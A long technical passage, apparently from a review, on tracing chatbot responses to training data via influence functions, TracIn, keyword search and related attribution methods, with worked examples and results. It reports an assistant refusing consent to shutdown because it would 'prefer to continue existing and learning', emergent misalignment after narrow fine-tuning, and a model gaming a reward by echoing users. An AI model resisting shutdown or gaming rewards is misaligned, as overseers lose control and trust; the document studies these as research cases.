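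3. The distance they move depends on the curvature of the average loss. If the loss rises steeply around the old minimum, the parameters move only a little. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature, and the move is approximately (1/n) × H⁻¹g_z.
4. The product of this move and the response's gradient g_r gives the change in the response's loss:

influence of z ≈ (1/n) × g_r · H⁻¹g_z

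A positive value means that the example made the response more likely. (Zhu and Cangelosi's score has the opposite sign, because it describes what happens to the loss when z counts for more.)

Suppose a chatbot has only two parameters, the first for general friendliness and the second for what it says about animal shelters. It has 1,000 training examples. Example A is a friendly greeting, and example B is a conversation about a shelter. With invented numbers, the gradient of the shelter remark is (1, 1), that of A is (2, 0) and that of B is (0, 1). Hundreds of conversations depend on friendliness, so the curvature is 4 for the first parameter. Few mention shelters, so it is 0.5 for the second. If the parameters don't interact, multiplying by H⁻¹ just means dividing by these two numbers:

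influence of A ≈ (1/1,000) × (1 × 2/4 + 1 × 0) = 0.0005

influence of B ≈ (1/1,000) × (1 × 0 + 1 × 1/0.5) = 0.002

B has four times the influence of A, although A has the larger gradient. Many other examples would keep the chatbot friendly if A were missing, but few could replace B. Both effects are tiny, as even removing B makes the remark only about 0.2 per cent less likely.

### TracIn: adding up the training steps

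Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from what happened during training. Suppose that one training step uses only example z, and that the step size is η. The step changes the parameters by −η × g_z, so the response's loss falls by about η × (g_r · g_z). If the two gradients point in similar directions, making z more likely also made the response more likely. Their method, TracIn, adds up these amounts:

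TracIn score of z = sum of η × (g_r · g_z) over all steps that used z

Without the approximation, the scores of all the examples would add up to the total drop in the response's loss over training.

Real training steps use batches because training on one example at a time would be far too slow, according to *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022). TracIn therefore gives each example in a batch its share of the sum. Replaying every step would also be impractical, so the usual version computes the gradients only at checkpoints, the copies of the model that developers save during training. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, this can make the estimates less accurate. The choice of checkpoint also matters. On a small network that recognises handwritten digits, a single checkpoint from the middle of training was more informative than the last one, because most gradients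 had become small by the end.

Suppose that the chatbot has two checkpoints and a step size of 0.1:

| | Shelter remark | Example A (greeting) | Example B (shelter) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the early checkpoint | (2, 1) | (3, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Gradient at the final checkpoint | (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) |
| TracIn score | – | 0.1 × 6 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.8 | 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 |
| Influence function, before dividing by n | – | 0.5 | 2.0 |

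TracIn ranks A first because A did more to make the remark likely during training, whereas the influence function ranks B first because removing B would reduce the remark's probability more. Garima and colleagues similarly note that if the training data contain several near-identical examples, deleting one probably changes nothing, even though together they had an effect. As with the two turns about the vegetarian guest, leave-one-out suits a developer considering deleting one example, but not someone asking how the model learned a behaviour.

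### Curvature in a large model

The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter. For a model with eight billion parameters, that is 6.4 × 10¹⁹ numbers, which makes the matrix far too large to store or invert. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches a true minimum, so the Hessian may have no usable inverse. Researchers therefore replace the Hessian with a related matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix, and add a small constant to its diagonal to guarantee that an inverse exists.

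This curvature matrix is just as large, so researchers approximate its inverse too. LiSSA refines its estimate through repeated small corrections, but it often needs thousands, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and approximates the layer's curvature matrix using two much smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, this replaces about 280 trillion entries with 34 million.

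In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters, compared with a maximum of 300 million in earlier work. One text they studied was an assistant's response to a user who asks for its consent to be shut down. The assistant refuses, saying it would "prefer to continue existing and learning".

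For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential passages shared short strings of words with this response but had little to do with its meaning. One was a news report about a government that "has no right to continue existing". For the 52-billion-parameter model, the two most influential passages shared the response's theme but few of its words. The first came from a science-fiction novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with the crew to stay, and the second was about a man close to dying of thirst in a desert.

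The study by Grosse and colleagues doesn't establish that the assistant refused because its training data contained stories about Hal. A fine-tuned assistant wrote the response, but the study computed influence on the pre-trained model, so any effect of fine-tuning is missing. The study also searched only a fraction of the pre-training data and may have missed more influential passages. Influence was spread over many passages, so no single story is likely to have caused the refusal. There is better evidence that, as models get larger, the most influential passages go from sharing words with the response to sharing its themes. Even in the large models, though, a training passage lost nearly all its influence when its key phrases came in the opposite order.

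The estimates are also uncertain. Earlier research found that influence functions poorly predict the results of actual retraining in neural networks. Grosse and colleagues therefore checked EK-FAC against a quantity that describes small changes around the trained model's parameters. They left open how well that quantity reflects training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They explain that the approximation of the inverse Hessian is inaccurate for models this large, that fine-tuning may not reach a minimum, and that a change in the parameters doesn't necessarily change what the model does. Research in 2026 has made progress on some of these problems.

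### From one response to a trait

Someone who asks why a chatbot flattered a user probably cares about flattery in general, more than about the exact words. Influence functions explain the exact words, including everything incidental in them. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the response's loss with the strength of a trait inside the model. The trait is a direction v among the activations of one layer, and its strength for an input is the product v · a, where a is the activation vector. The score of a training example is then

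gradient of (v · a) · H⁻¹g_z

with the sign chosen so that a high score means the example strengthens the trait.

In one case, a fine-tuned model advised a user who wanted revenge to buy a weapon, and also mentioned identity verification, privacy and free-speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by topic to see which topics influenced the answer. Ordinary influence functions identified legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences. Concept Influence, using a direction for "evil", identified historical oppression, conspiracy theories and crime.

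The rankings were tested by retraining models on parts of four fine-tuning sets, each half harmless and half harmful, with material such as bad medical advice or insecure code. When the top-ranked examples were removed, a language model judged the retrained models' answers to be less "evil", and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions on all four sets. Training only on the top-ranked 10 to 20 per cent could produce a worse model than training on everything.

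A much simpler method, Vector Filter, often came close. It measures how strongly each training example activates the trait direction in the original model, without using gradients. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, compared with about 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence. This method also relies on resemblance, but to a trait instead of a sentence, so it predictably struggled with examples that induce a trait without resembling it. In one set of maths problems, half had mistakes in the solutions. Training on these mistakes made a model more "evil", but Vector Filter sometimes missed them entirely because they don't look evil.

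Vector Filter did well on real conversations, where toxic examples mostly look toxic. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on the English part of OpenAssistant Conversations, a set of chats written by volunteers. Training on all of it raised the model's score on a test of multi-turn conversation from 38 to 67, and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave scores of 67 and 0.8. This is weak evidence that Vector Filter ranks conversations better than the gradient methods do, because the 1.5-point difference in "evil" scores is small and this was the best result of all the settings they tried.

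Because its target is different, Concept Influence can explain why a model tends to give vengeful advice, but not why it mentioned identity verification in this answer.

### The optimiser matters

TracIn assumes that each training step moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient. This is true of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), but developers now train nearly all language models with AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and takes smaller steps relative to the gradient for parameters whose gradients are usually large. If AdamW cuts the step for friendliness in the two-parameter chatbot to a quarter, A's contribution at the final checkpoint falls from 0.2 to 0.05, below B's 0.1.

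Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this matters. They removed an example from a single training step, reran the rest of training as before, and recorded the change in the loss on a test text. They then compared these true effects with two estimates. Unlike TracIn, both follow the effect of a step through all the later steps. One assumes SGD, and the other, AdamW-influence, models the optimiser actually used. The table gives each estimate's rank correlation with the true effects for two language models.

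| Model and training text | Learning rate | Assuming SGD | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 10⁻⁴ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia articles | 10⁻⁵ | 0.48 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions with answers | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions with answers | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

Using the right optimiser roughly doubled most of these correlations. The remaining error comes mainly from treating the effect of each step as linear. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and in experiments on small image classifiers it also grew with the number of steps remaining. Estimates should therefore be most reliable for examples from late in training, which makes them better suited to explaining what a chatbot learned in a short final round of fine-tuning than to tracing a remark back to the early months of pre-training.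 Even for fine-tuning, a correlation of 0.28 is too low to trust the ranking of individual examples.

Deng and colleagues also derived a formula that predicts, without retraining, which scores are likely to be wrong. On the image classifiers, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the errors. If it works as well for language models, a developer could see which scores to ignore.

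### When keyword search does better

Plain keyword search is a simpler alternative to gradient methods. The usual method is BM25, a refinement of TF-IDF that also accounts for document length. It beats every gradient method on some benchmarks but loses on others.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that these benchmarks differ in their training data, questions and tasks all at once, so nobody can tell which difference is responsible. They built a benchmark, CATT, in which they could change one thing at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The model could have learned these facts only from the documents they wrote, so they knew which documents an attribution method should find.

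BM25 did well throughout because a question about a made-up function and the right documents both contain the function's name. Most gradient methods did badly. TRAK, one of the better ones, found about 90 per cent of the right documents when each fact had one document, but less than 10 per cent when it had 50. EK-FAC fell from 70 to 45 per cent over the same change. When the researchers added documents that copied the format of the questions but described other functions, TRAK found almost none of the right documents.

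Yu and colleagues traced the failures to two causes. A document's score is normally an average over all its tokens, although only a few of them state the fact, so the useful signal gets lost among the rest. The standard loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token the probability p, then

gradient of −log p = (1 − p) × gradient of −log(p / (1 − p))

Once the model has learned a fact, it predicts the decisive token with near certainty. If it gives that token a probability of p = 0.99, the factor 1 − p shrinks the gradient to a hundredth. In "I volunteer at an animal shelter", a well-trained chatbot might be almost sure of "shelter" after "animal", so the word that matters most for the remark about the shelter would contribute almost nothing to the gradient.

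The remedy is to use the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and to average only the highest-scoring tokens. For the simplest method, which just multiplies the two gradients, the share of right documents it found on one version of the function task changed as follows:

| Loss | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1% | 30% |
| Log-odds | 35% | 100% |

These changes also helped on an existing benchmark of real facts, where Yu and colleagues removed the top-ranked documents and retrained the model. With the largest removals, the changes increased the drop in the model's accuracy from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK (using log-odds alone) and from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. Nearly all of the improvement came from the log-odds, since choosing the top tokens changed the results by at most six points in either direction. The main limitation for dialogue is that every answer in CATT is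 a single token, while a conversational reply has many tokens, each of which may have its own sources.

How well BM25 works also depends on the kind of text being explained. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, trained one small model on Wikipedia abstracts and another on books from Project Gutenberg. Their method, DABGO, briefly trains one copy of the model towards a generated text and another away from it, then ranks the training passages by how much their loss differs between the two copies.

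To compare methods, the researchers trained the model for one more step on the top-ranked passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed. The table gives the average change in per cent, for the top passage alone and for the top 20.

| Method | Wikipedia, top 1 | Wikipedia, top 20 | Books, top 1 | Books, top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 1.6 | 8.9 | 42.9 | 42.8 |
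| BM25 (shared words) | 159.1 | 68.3 | 75.7 | 104.4 |
| Gecko (similar meaning) | 43.5 | 14.5 | 127.5 | 258.5 |
| TrackStar (gradients) | 3.9 | 10.3 | 61.7 | 60.6 |
| DABGO | 133.8 | 76.7 | 98.3 | 470.7 |

On Wikipedia, BM25 found the single most effective passage. Facts involve names, and a passage with the same names is often the one the model learned the fact from. On the books, where style matters more, DABGO's top 20 passages had over four times the effect of BM25's. Two passages can share an author's style without sharing any unusual words, and a style's influence is spread over many passages.

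The measure counts falls in probability as well as rises, so a high score doesn't mean the passages made the text more likely. It also favors DABGO, which itself works by taking a few training steps. A small retraining test on four texts generated by the book model avoids this bias. Retraining without DABGO's top passages raised the loss more than retraining without the other methods' top passages.

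For a chatbot, this suggests using keyword search when a response contains a name, a date or a quotation, and a gradient method when the question is about tone. The shelter remark is in between because "animal shelter" is distinctive enough to search for, but the habit of talking about volunteering is not.

### Tools that search the training data

Gradient methods are still too slow to explain every response in a chat product, so tools for everyday use rely on search. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which finds stretches of a response that appear word for word in the training data of the institute's OLMo models and shows the documents that contain them. Its developers warn that a match does not prove that the document caused the response or supports its claims.

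A long, unusual match is still good evidence that the model has memorised something, since such a passage is unlikely to arise by chance. But the text may appear in hundreds of documents, and the search doesn't show which one the model learned it from. Common phrases match a great many documents, while paraphrases are easily missed. For example, the tutor's "a volunteer of the animal shelter" and "I volunteer at an animal shelter" share no phrase longer than "animal shelter".

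Searching by meaning can find paraphrases. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built this kind of search into Steerling-8B, a model they designed to be easier to explain. A separate, smaller model had already turned about 11 billion chunks of training text into vectors. For each chunk of a response, the system averages Steerling's internal vectors, and a small network maps the average into the smaller model's vector space. The system then returns the training chunks with the most similar vectors.

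In a test with 1,000 chunks from the index, the search ranked the chunk it was looking for among the top ten results 96.8 per cent of the time. This shows that the fast, approximate search works, but the test did not check the translation step or whether the chunks influenced a response.

Madsen and colleagues write that they don't estimate the effect of removing a training example, because the calculation is infeasible at their scale. They call their method a proxy for influence, not a causal account. Their abstract is less careful and says that Steerling "attributes the output" to training data, which a reader could easily take as a causal claim.

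They also suggest uses that would require knowing which training examples caused a response. One is to check whether a model is relying on a company's fine-tuning data or on what it learned in pre-training. If both contain a passage about volunteering at a shelter, the search will rank the passage closer in meaning to the response first, even if the model learned the response from the other one.

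## Separating pre-training from fine-tuning

The small chatbots that Sankar and colleagues tested in 2019 were each trained on only one set of conversations, so searching that set would have covered all the training data that could have shaped a response. Around the same time, developers began building dialogue models by fine-tuning networks already trained on books or web pages. Responses from these models depend on at least two sets of training data, but attribution methods usually search only one.

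### TransferTransfo

In an early case, *TransferTransfo*, Wolf, Sanh and colleagues (2019) started from OpenAI's GPT, a 12-layer decoder-only transformer pre-trained on over 7,000 unpublished books, and fine-tuned it on Persona-Chat. The people who wrote the conversations in Persona-Chat each played a character with a persona of a few sentences, such as "I like to ski" and "I hate Mexican food".

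The model's input is one sequence that joins the persona, the last three to five utterances and the response. Each token's vector is the sum of three vectors: one for the word, one for its position, and one that shows whether it belongs to the persona, the first speaker or the second speaker. GPT learned the first two kinds during pre-training on books, and the third only during fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning trained the model to predict the tokens of the human response and to pick that response out from a few random utterances. To choose what users saw, the software generated several candidate responses and ranked them by a mix of their probability and the model's score on the second task. It also blocked candidates that copied the persona or earlier utterances. An attribution based only on log P(y | x) would miss any effect the persona had through the ranking or the block.

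TransferTransfo came first on all three automatic measures in ConvAI2, a 2018 chatbot competition. Its perplexity was 16.28, compared with 29.8 for the organisers' LSTM with attention. It picked the human response out of 20 candidates 80.7 per cent of the time, compared with 55.2 per cent for the organisers' best model. Its F1 score for word overlap with the human response was 19.5, but that score means little. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that a program that always replied "i am you to do and your is like" would have scored 19.6.

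Human judges ranked TransferTransfo second, rating their enjoyment of the chat 2.68 out of 4. The winner, which also started from GPT, scored 3.11. In 100 conversations, TransferTransfo began a response with a question word 107 times, while humans did so 12 times. The fine-tuning data is an unlikely cause, because humans wrote those conversations in much the same setting. The method of choosing responses may have caused the difference, in which case no training example would explain it.

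The published accounts also disagree about the pre-training data. Wolf and colleagues name the collection of books, and argue against using the Billion Word Benchmark because its sentences are shuffled. Dinan and colleagues list that benchmark as part of the model's pre-training data, and give the same three test scores as Wolf and colleagues. Anyone tracing a response to the model's pre-training would first have to find out which account is right.

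The design spread quickly to other kinds of dialogue. *Hello, It's GPT-2* (Budzianowski and Vulić, 2019) applied it to bookings and enquiries by writing the user's requirements and the database results as plain text in the same sequence. This helps input attribution because a method can score these inputs as tokens.

### DialoGPT

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained *DialoGPT* on far more conversation, 147 million exchanges from the discussion site Reddit. They trained models of three sizes, both from scratch and starting from GPT-2, so their results show how much pre-training added on average. In the table, NIST measures overlap with human responses and gives more weight to informative phrases. Variety is the share of two-word sequences in the responses that are distinct.

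| Parameters | NIST, from scratch | NIST, from GPT-2 | Variety, from scratch | Variety, from GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 1.37 | 2.41 | 15.9% | 39.9% |
| 345 million | 3.08 | 3.06 | 25.6% | 26.3% |
| 762 million | 3.10 | 2.90 | 29.3% | 29.9% |

Starting from GPT-2 helped the smallest model a lot and made almost no difference to the other two. At least on these measures, a larger model apparently did not need GPT-2's pre-training if it had enough conversation to learn from. The versions with and without that pre-training may still have given different responses to the same message, which averages would not show.

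The averages also don't show where a particular fact came from. When asked for the boiling point of water, DialoGPT replied "I think it's about 212 F." Zhang and colleagues suggest that it learned such facts from Reddit, but a version that started from GPT-2 could just as well have learned this one from the web pages GPT-2 was trained on. Tuan and colleagues used LERG to explain a DialoGPT model that was further trained on DailyDialog, so three training sets could have shaped its responses.

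### How much the conversation explains

A response can be likely whatever the user says. LERG's scores make this visible, because Tuan and colleagues designed them to add up to roughly log P(y | x) − log P(y). The second term reflects the model's training. Here are two responses with invented numbers:

| Response | With the conversation | Without it | Left to attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock ("I don't know") | −4.0 | −4.3 | 0.3 |
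| Specific ("Try the night train to Vienna") | −9 | −15 | 6 |

The conversation makes the stock response about 1.35 times more likely and the specific one about 400 times more likely. The stock response is still almost 150 times more probable than the specific one, but the model gave it most of that probability before the user wrote anything. Dividing the increase of 0.3 in its log probability among the words of the conversation therefore explains very little about why the stock response is probable.

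A heatmap can hide this difference. If the software scales the colours so that the top word is always darkest, a total of 0.3 looks the same as a total of 6. Showing the total next to the scores would help readers tell when to look for the explanation in the training data instead.

DialoGPT's developers used almost the same quantity to avoid dull responses. By Bayes' rule,

log P(y | x) − log P(y) = log P(x | y) − log P(x)

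The last term is the same for every response to a given conversation. Ranking responses by P(x | y), the probability of the conversation given the response, therefore ranks them by how much the conversation explains. Zhang and colleagues trained a second model to estimate P(x | y), sampled 16 responses and kept the best. Variety rose from 26 to 46 per cent. (The equation holds only approximately here, because two separately trained networks won't agree exactly.)

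A model trained with the same quantity as its reward learned to repeat the user's message. A repeated message depends on the conversation about as strongly as any response can, so a large total does not indicate that a response is good.

The total also depends on whether "without the conversation" means without the persona too. If the persona includes "I like to ski" and the chatbot talks about skiing, deleting only the earlier utterances may barely change the response's probability, while deleting the persona as well could make the response very unlikely. The same choice arises with the system prompt of a current chat model.

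### Several stages, one response

The part that the conversation doesn't explain comes from training, and it is tempting to divide it among the stages. If a developer has the model from before and after fine-tuning, both can score the same response. Suppose that the specific response above has these log-probabilities:

| Model | Without the conversation | With the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | −16 | −14 |
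| After fine-tuning | −15 | −9 |

Fine-tuning and the conversation together raise the log-probability by 7. If fine-tuning is added first, it contributes 1 and the conversation contributes 6. If the conversation is added first, it contributes 2 and fine-tuning contributes 5. The splits differ because 4 of the 7 appear only when both are present, perhaps because fine-tuning taught the model to use what the user says. A Shapley value averages the two splits, giving fine-tuning 3 and the conversation 4, but this is a convention for sharing credit and doesn't mean that the two had separate effects of those sizes.

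Current chat models usually have a stage of preference training too. In one common method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the model writes responses, called rollouts, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Shu, Zhang and Hullman (2026), in *Learning from the Right Rollouts*, give the reward as

total reward = R(x, y) − β × log [ P(y | x) / P_ref(y | x) ]

R is the score from a reward model, and P_ref is the probability from a frozen copy of the model as it was before this stage. The second term penalises the model for moving away from that copy, and β sets how strict the penalty is. If training found the best possible solution, the result would be

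log P(y | x) = log P_ref(y | x) + R(x, y) / β − c(x)

where c(x) is the same for every response to x. Suppose that β is 0.1 and the reward model scores one reply 0.3 higher than another. The odds of the first reply over the second would then grow by a factor of e³, or about 20. If the earlier model had considered the first reply a thousand times less likely, it would remain the less likely one.

Real training does not fully reach this solution, but the formula shows why attribution gets harder. The earlier training stages still affect the response through P_ref. When the reward model was trained on people's judgements, each judgement affects the response only through the reward model, so an attribution method would have to trace influence through both networks.

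The stages also have different objectives. Pre-training usually scores the model on every token of a document, fine-tuning often scores it only on the tokens of the response, and PPO scores it on the reward. Gradient scores from different stages are therefore not on the same scale, so a developer can't simply merge the rankings. A more practical problem is that many companies don't publish their pre-training data, and even Grosse and colleagues, who worked with Anthropic's own models, searched only a fraction of it.

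### Does pre-training supply only grammar?

Shi and colleagues wrote in 2020, describing their English-tutoring system, that GPT-2's pre-training "only equips the transfer learning model with fundamental grammar", while fine-tuning controls the content and length of the responses. If so, searching the fine-tuning data would be enough to trace a response to training data. They ran no experiment to support this claim, but later work is relevant to it.

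Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, swapped fine-tuning data between two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose developers had published their training data. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times with different random seeds, and measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models. To test for anchoring, for example, they asked a model to choose an allocation, with or without first asking whether the allocation would exceed 74 per cent. If fine-tuning controls content, models with the same fine-tuning data should have similar biases.

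Instead, models with the same pre-training resembled each other more, and the random seed made only a small difference. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture as well as in pre-training, so the main experiment alone can't separate the effects of the two. But the pattern also held for Llama 2 and Mistral models that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pre-training is the main cause of the biases, but their figures suggest a more even division between pre-training and fine-tuning. On one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, both models scored close to zero before fine-tuning (0.04 and −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1). With their original fine-tuning, OLMo's score fell to −0.32 and T5's rose to 0.50. Fine-tuning was needed for this bias to appear, while pre-training seems to have had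 more influence than fine-tuning on which pattern of biases a model ended up with.

Grammar has little to do with how a model responds to an anchor, so the claim from 2020 is too strong. Half of it may still hold for Shi's tutor, whose fine-tuning data was full of people talking about their jobs and pets and could well have taught the model to say that it volunteers somewhere. But GPT-2's pre-training data probably included web text about animal shelters, and a search of the fine-tuning data can't show how much that mattered.

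### When narrow fine-tuning changes unrelated responses

Fine-tuning can also affect responses unrelated to its subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained chat model on examples of insecure code. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to unrelated messages such as "I am bored". Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Searching the training data for text similar to such an answer would not find the insecure code.

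Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, reproduced the effect with several narrow datasets, including risky financial advice. They also collected real people's answers to chemistry questions from a question-and-answer site and made two datasets with the same questions, one with the most upvoted answers and one with the most downvoted. Training on either dataset made the model's responses to unrelated questions worse, although the downvoted answers did more damage, so some of the harm doesn't require bad examples.

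One explanation is that further training wears away the safety training, so the model falls back on what it learned in pre-training. Zhang and colleagues examined this by comparing the narrowly fine-tuned models with the original pre-trained ones, question by question. Language models rated how harmless the answers were. The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.30, both on 1,414 everyday questions and on 320 questions about harmful topics.

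A correlation of 0.30 means the pre-trained model's ratings account for about 9 per cent of the variation between questions. Even this may overstate the link, because almost any model would answer some questions badly. The two models' typical ratings also usually differed. Simple reversion to pre-training therefore explains only a small part of the effect.

The model's state just before the narrow training was more informative. Zhang and colleagues recorded its activations on each question and used them to predict how harmless the later answers would be. The predictions accounted for 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in harmlessness. The bad examples seem to push the model in a general direction, while earlier training helps determine which questions show the effect. The insecure code may explain why a reply to "I am bored" is harmful, but the reply's wording and ideas must come from somewhere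 else.

### Deleting, repeating and rewriting examples

The most direct way to test whether fine-tuning examples shaped a behaviour is to change them and retrain the model. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, did this for abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used influence functions to rank the fine-tuning examples by their estimated effect on abstention in 300 test questions. One example estimated to encourage abstention asked for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and its response explained that she is fictional.

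They then took 2.5 per cent of the data from one end of the ranking or the other and changed it in one of three ways. They deleted the examples, counted them twice, or kept the questions and rewrote the responses as either abstentions or answers. Each time, they retrained the model from the same starting point with the data in the same order. As a control, they made the same changes to random examples.

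Deleting examples or counting them twice had weak and inconsistent effects in all four models tested, sometimes the opposite of what the ranking predicted. Giving the examples other weights didn't help either. Rewriting the examples both raised and lowered abstention, as intended, and the change was larger when the examples were chosen by the ranking than when they were chosen at random.

They repeated the experiment with refusals of dangerous requests, using OLMo2-7B. The first two tests in the table contain harmful requests, while XSTest measures how well the model handles harmless requests that sound dangerous. Higher scores are better on every test. "Top-ranked" examples are those that supposedly encourage refusal.

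| Change | Examples | WildJailbreak | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Deleted | Top-ranked | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| Counted twice | Top-ranked | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Top-ranked | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| Rewritten to refuse | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten to comply | Top-ranked | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
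| Rewritten to comply | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |

Rewriting the top-ranked examples as refusals made the model safer on WildJailbreak, but it also halved the score on XSTest. Rewriting them to comply did far more damage than deleting them. On WildJailbreak, though, rewriting random examples this way did nearly as much damage, so the presence of harmful answers in the data mattered much more there than which examples they replaced.

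Luo and colleagues argue that influence functions find useful examples, and that deletion fails to reveal this. That may be right for a developer who wants to change a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that the scores explain the behaviour. Rewriting an example teaches the model something new, so the effect of the rewrite is little evidence of what the original example taught. Deletion is the relevant test of whether the original example caused a refusal, and deleting the top-ranked examples barely changed anything.

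This has at least two possible explanations. The ranking may be wrong, or the behaviour may have so many sources that removing 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data makes no difference. Those sources could include other fine-tuning examples or something the model learned in pre-training. We can't tell these cases apart from this experiment because it left the pre-training unchanged.

### Attribution to rollouts

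Shu and colleagues adapted TracIn to reinforcement training, where the examples to score are the model's own rollouts. During PPO training, their method, I-PPO, scores each rollout by comparing its gradient with the average gradient of a set of reference solutions. It discards the rollout if the two gradients point in opposite directions. Among the remaining rollouts, it gives more weight to those with higher scores.

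They tested I-PPO on maths, physics and common-sense questions with five models of one to eight billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-3B on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Training | Share of all attempts correct | Share of problems solved in at least one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 55.6% | 85.5% |
| PPO | 59.1% | 85.5% |
| I-PPO | 69.9% | 86.0% |

I-PPO made the model answer correctly more often but hardly increased the number of problems it could solve at all. Shu and colleagues take this as a sign that reinforcement training mostly brings out abilities the model already has. If so, a rollout could explain why the model now prefers a correct solution, while the ability to produce that solution came from an earlier stage of training. Other models had larger gains in the number of problems they could solve, so this interpretation may not hold for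 all models.

Discarding half of the rollouts at random worked less well, so the scores contain useful information. Among rollouts with correct answers, GPT-4o judged the reasoning flawed or meaningless more often when the score was negative. But some of the gain may come from the reference solutions, which give I-PPO information that ordinary PPO doesn't use.

I-PPO scores a rollout by its effect on a set of solutions. To explain one chatbot response, a developer could use the gradient of that response instead of the average gradient over the set. The developer would also need the rollouts and checkpoints from throughout training, but I-PPO uses its rollouts only as a temporary dataset for the current step. Even with a complete record, the top-scoring rollout would be text that an earlier version of the model wrote, and to explain that text the developer would have to go back to the data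 that trained that version.

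## Testing whether an attribution is right

Nobody has a record of why a chatbot responded as it did, so researchers cannot check an attribution directly and use substitute tests instead. Ablation tests remove the top-scored inputs and measure how much the response changes. Planted-cause tests give a model a known reason for its response and check whether the attribution method finds it. Both measure faithfulness indirectly. Studies in which people judge or use an explanation mostly measure plausibility. Other tests check whether a document supports a response, which is a separate question from what caused it.

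### Inputs the model has never seen

The necessity and sufficiency tests assume that a model treats a conversation with missing words as if nobody had written them. Most chat models learn from complete text, so a gap may make the response less likely simply because the input is strange. The tests can therefore favor wrong attribution scores. A method that ranks "from" first in "Can you stop the dog from" will do well on the necessity test, because deleting the word breaks the sentence, even though it does little to explain why GPT-2 produced "barking".

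Madsen and colleagues make familiarity with the damaged inputs part of their definition of faithfulness. They define it relative to a model, a set of changes to the input and a tolerance ξ, and they set two conditions:

- **Agreement:** the scores predict how each change affects the output, so that |observed change − predicted change| ≤ ξ.
- **Validity:** the model's training covered inputs changed in this way.

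By this standard, the usual deletion tests are invalid for most chat models. Madsen and colleagues designed Steerling-8B to pass. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in tokens that a special mask token has replaced. Masking a word therefore produces a kind of input that the model knows from training. The score of token i is

score = ℓ(x) − ℓ(x with token i masked)

where ℓ is the model's raw output for the word to be explained, before its conversion to a probability.

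The definition is useful, but it also suits the model its authors built. A method that fails the validity condition isn't guaranteed to give correct attributions, but it can still do so. For example, a deletion test on an ordinary chat model may find the right sentence.

Even after a model is trained on masked inputs, a conversation missing only one turn may be unfamiliar to it. If training masks each token independently with probability 0.2, the chance that a particular ten-token sentence is masked entirely is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

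Validity also does not help when sources mask each other's effects. The leave-one-out scores of the two turns about the vegetarian guest satisfy the agreement condition when one turn is removed, but not when both are, because the scores add up to 0.4 and the actual drop is 4.0. A claim of faithfulness therefore means little unless it states which changes it covers.

### Methods that keep more words

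A milder kind of ablation avoids cutting out the top words altogether. In a test that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, each token's score, between 0 and 1, is its probability of staying in the input. If a token does not stay, the test replaces its vector with zeros. Let D be the distance between the model's original predictions and its predictions on the damaged input, and D₀ the distance when every token is blank. Then

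sufficiency = (D₀ − D) / D₀, or zero if this is negative

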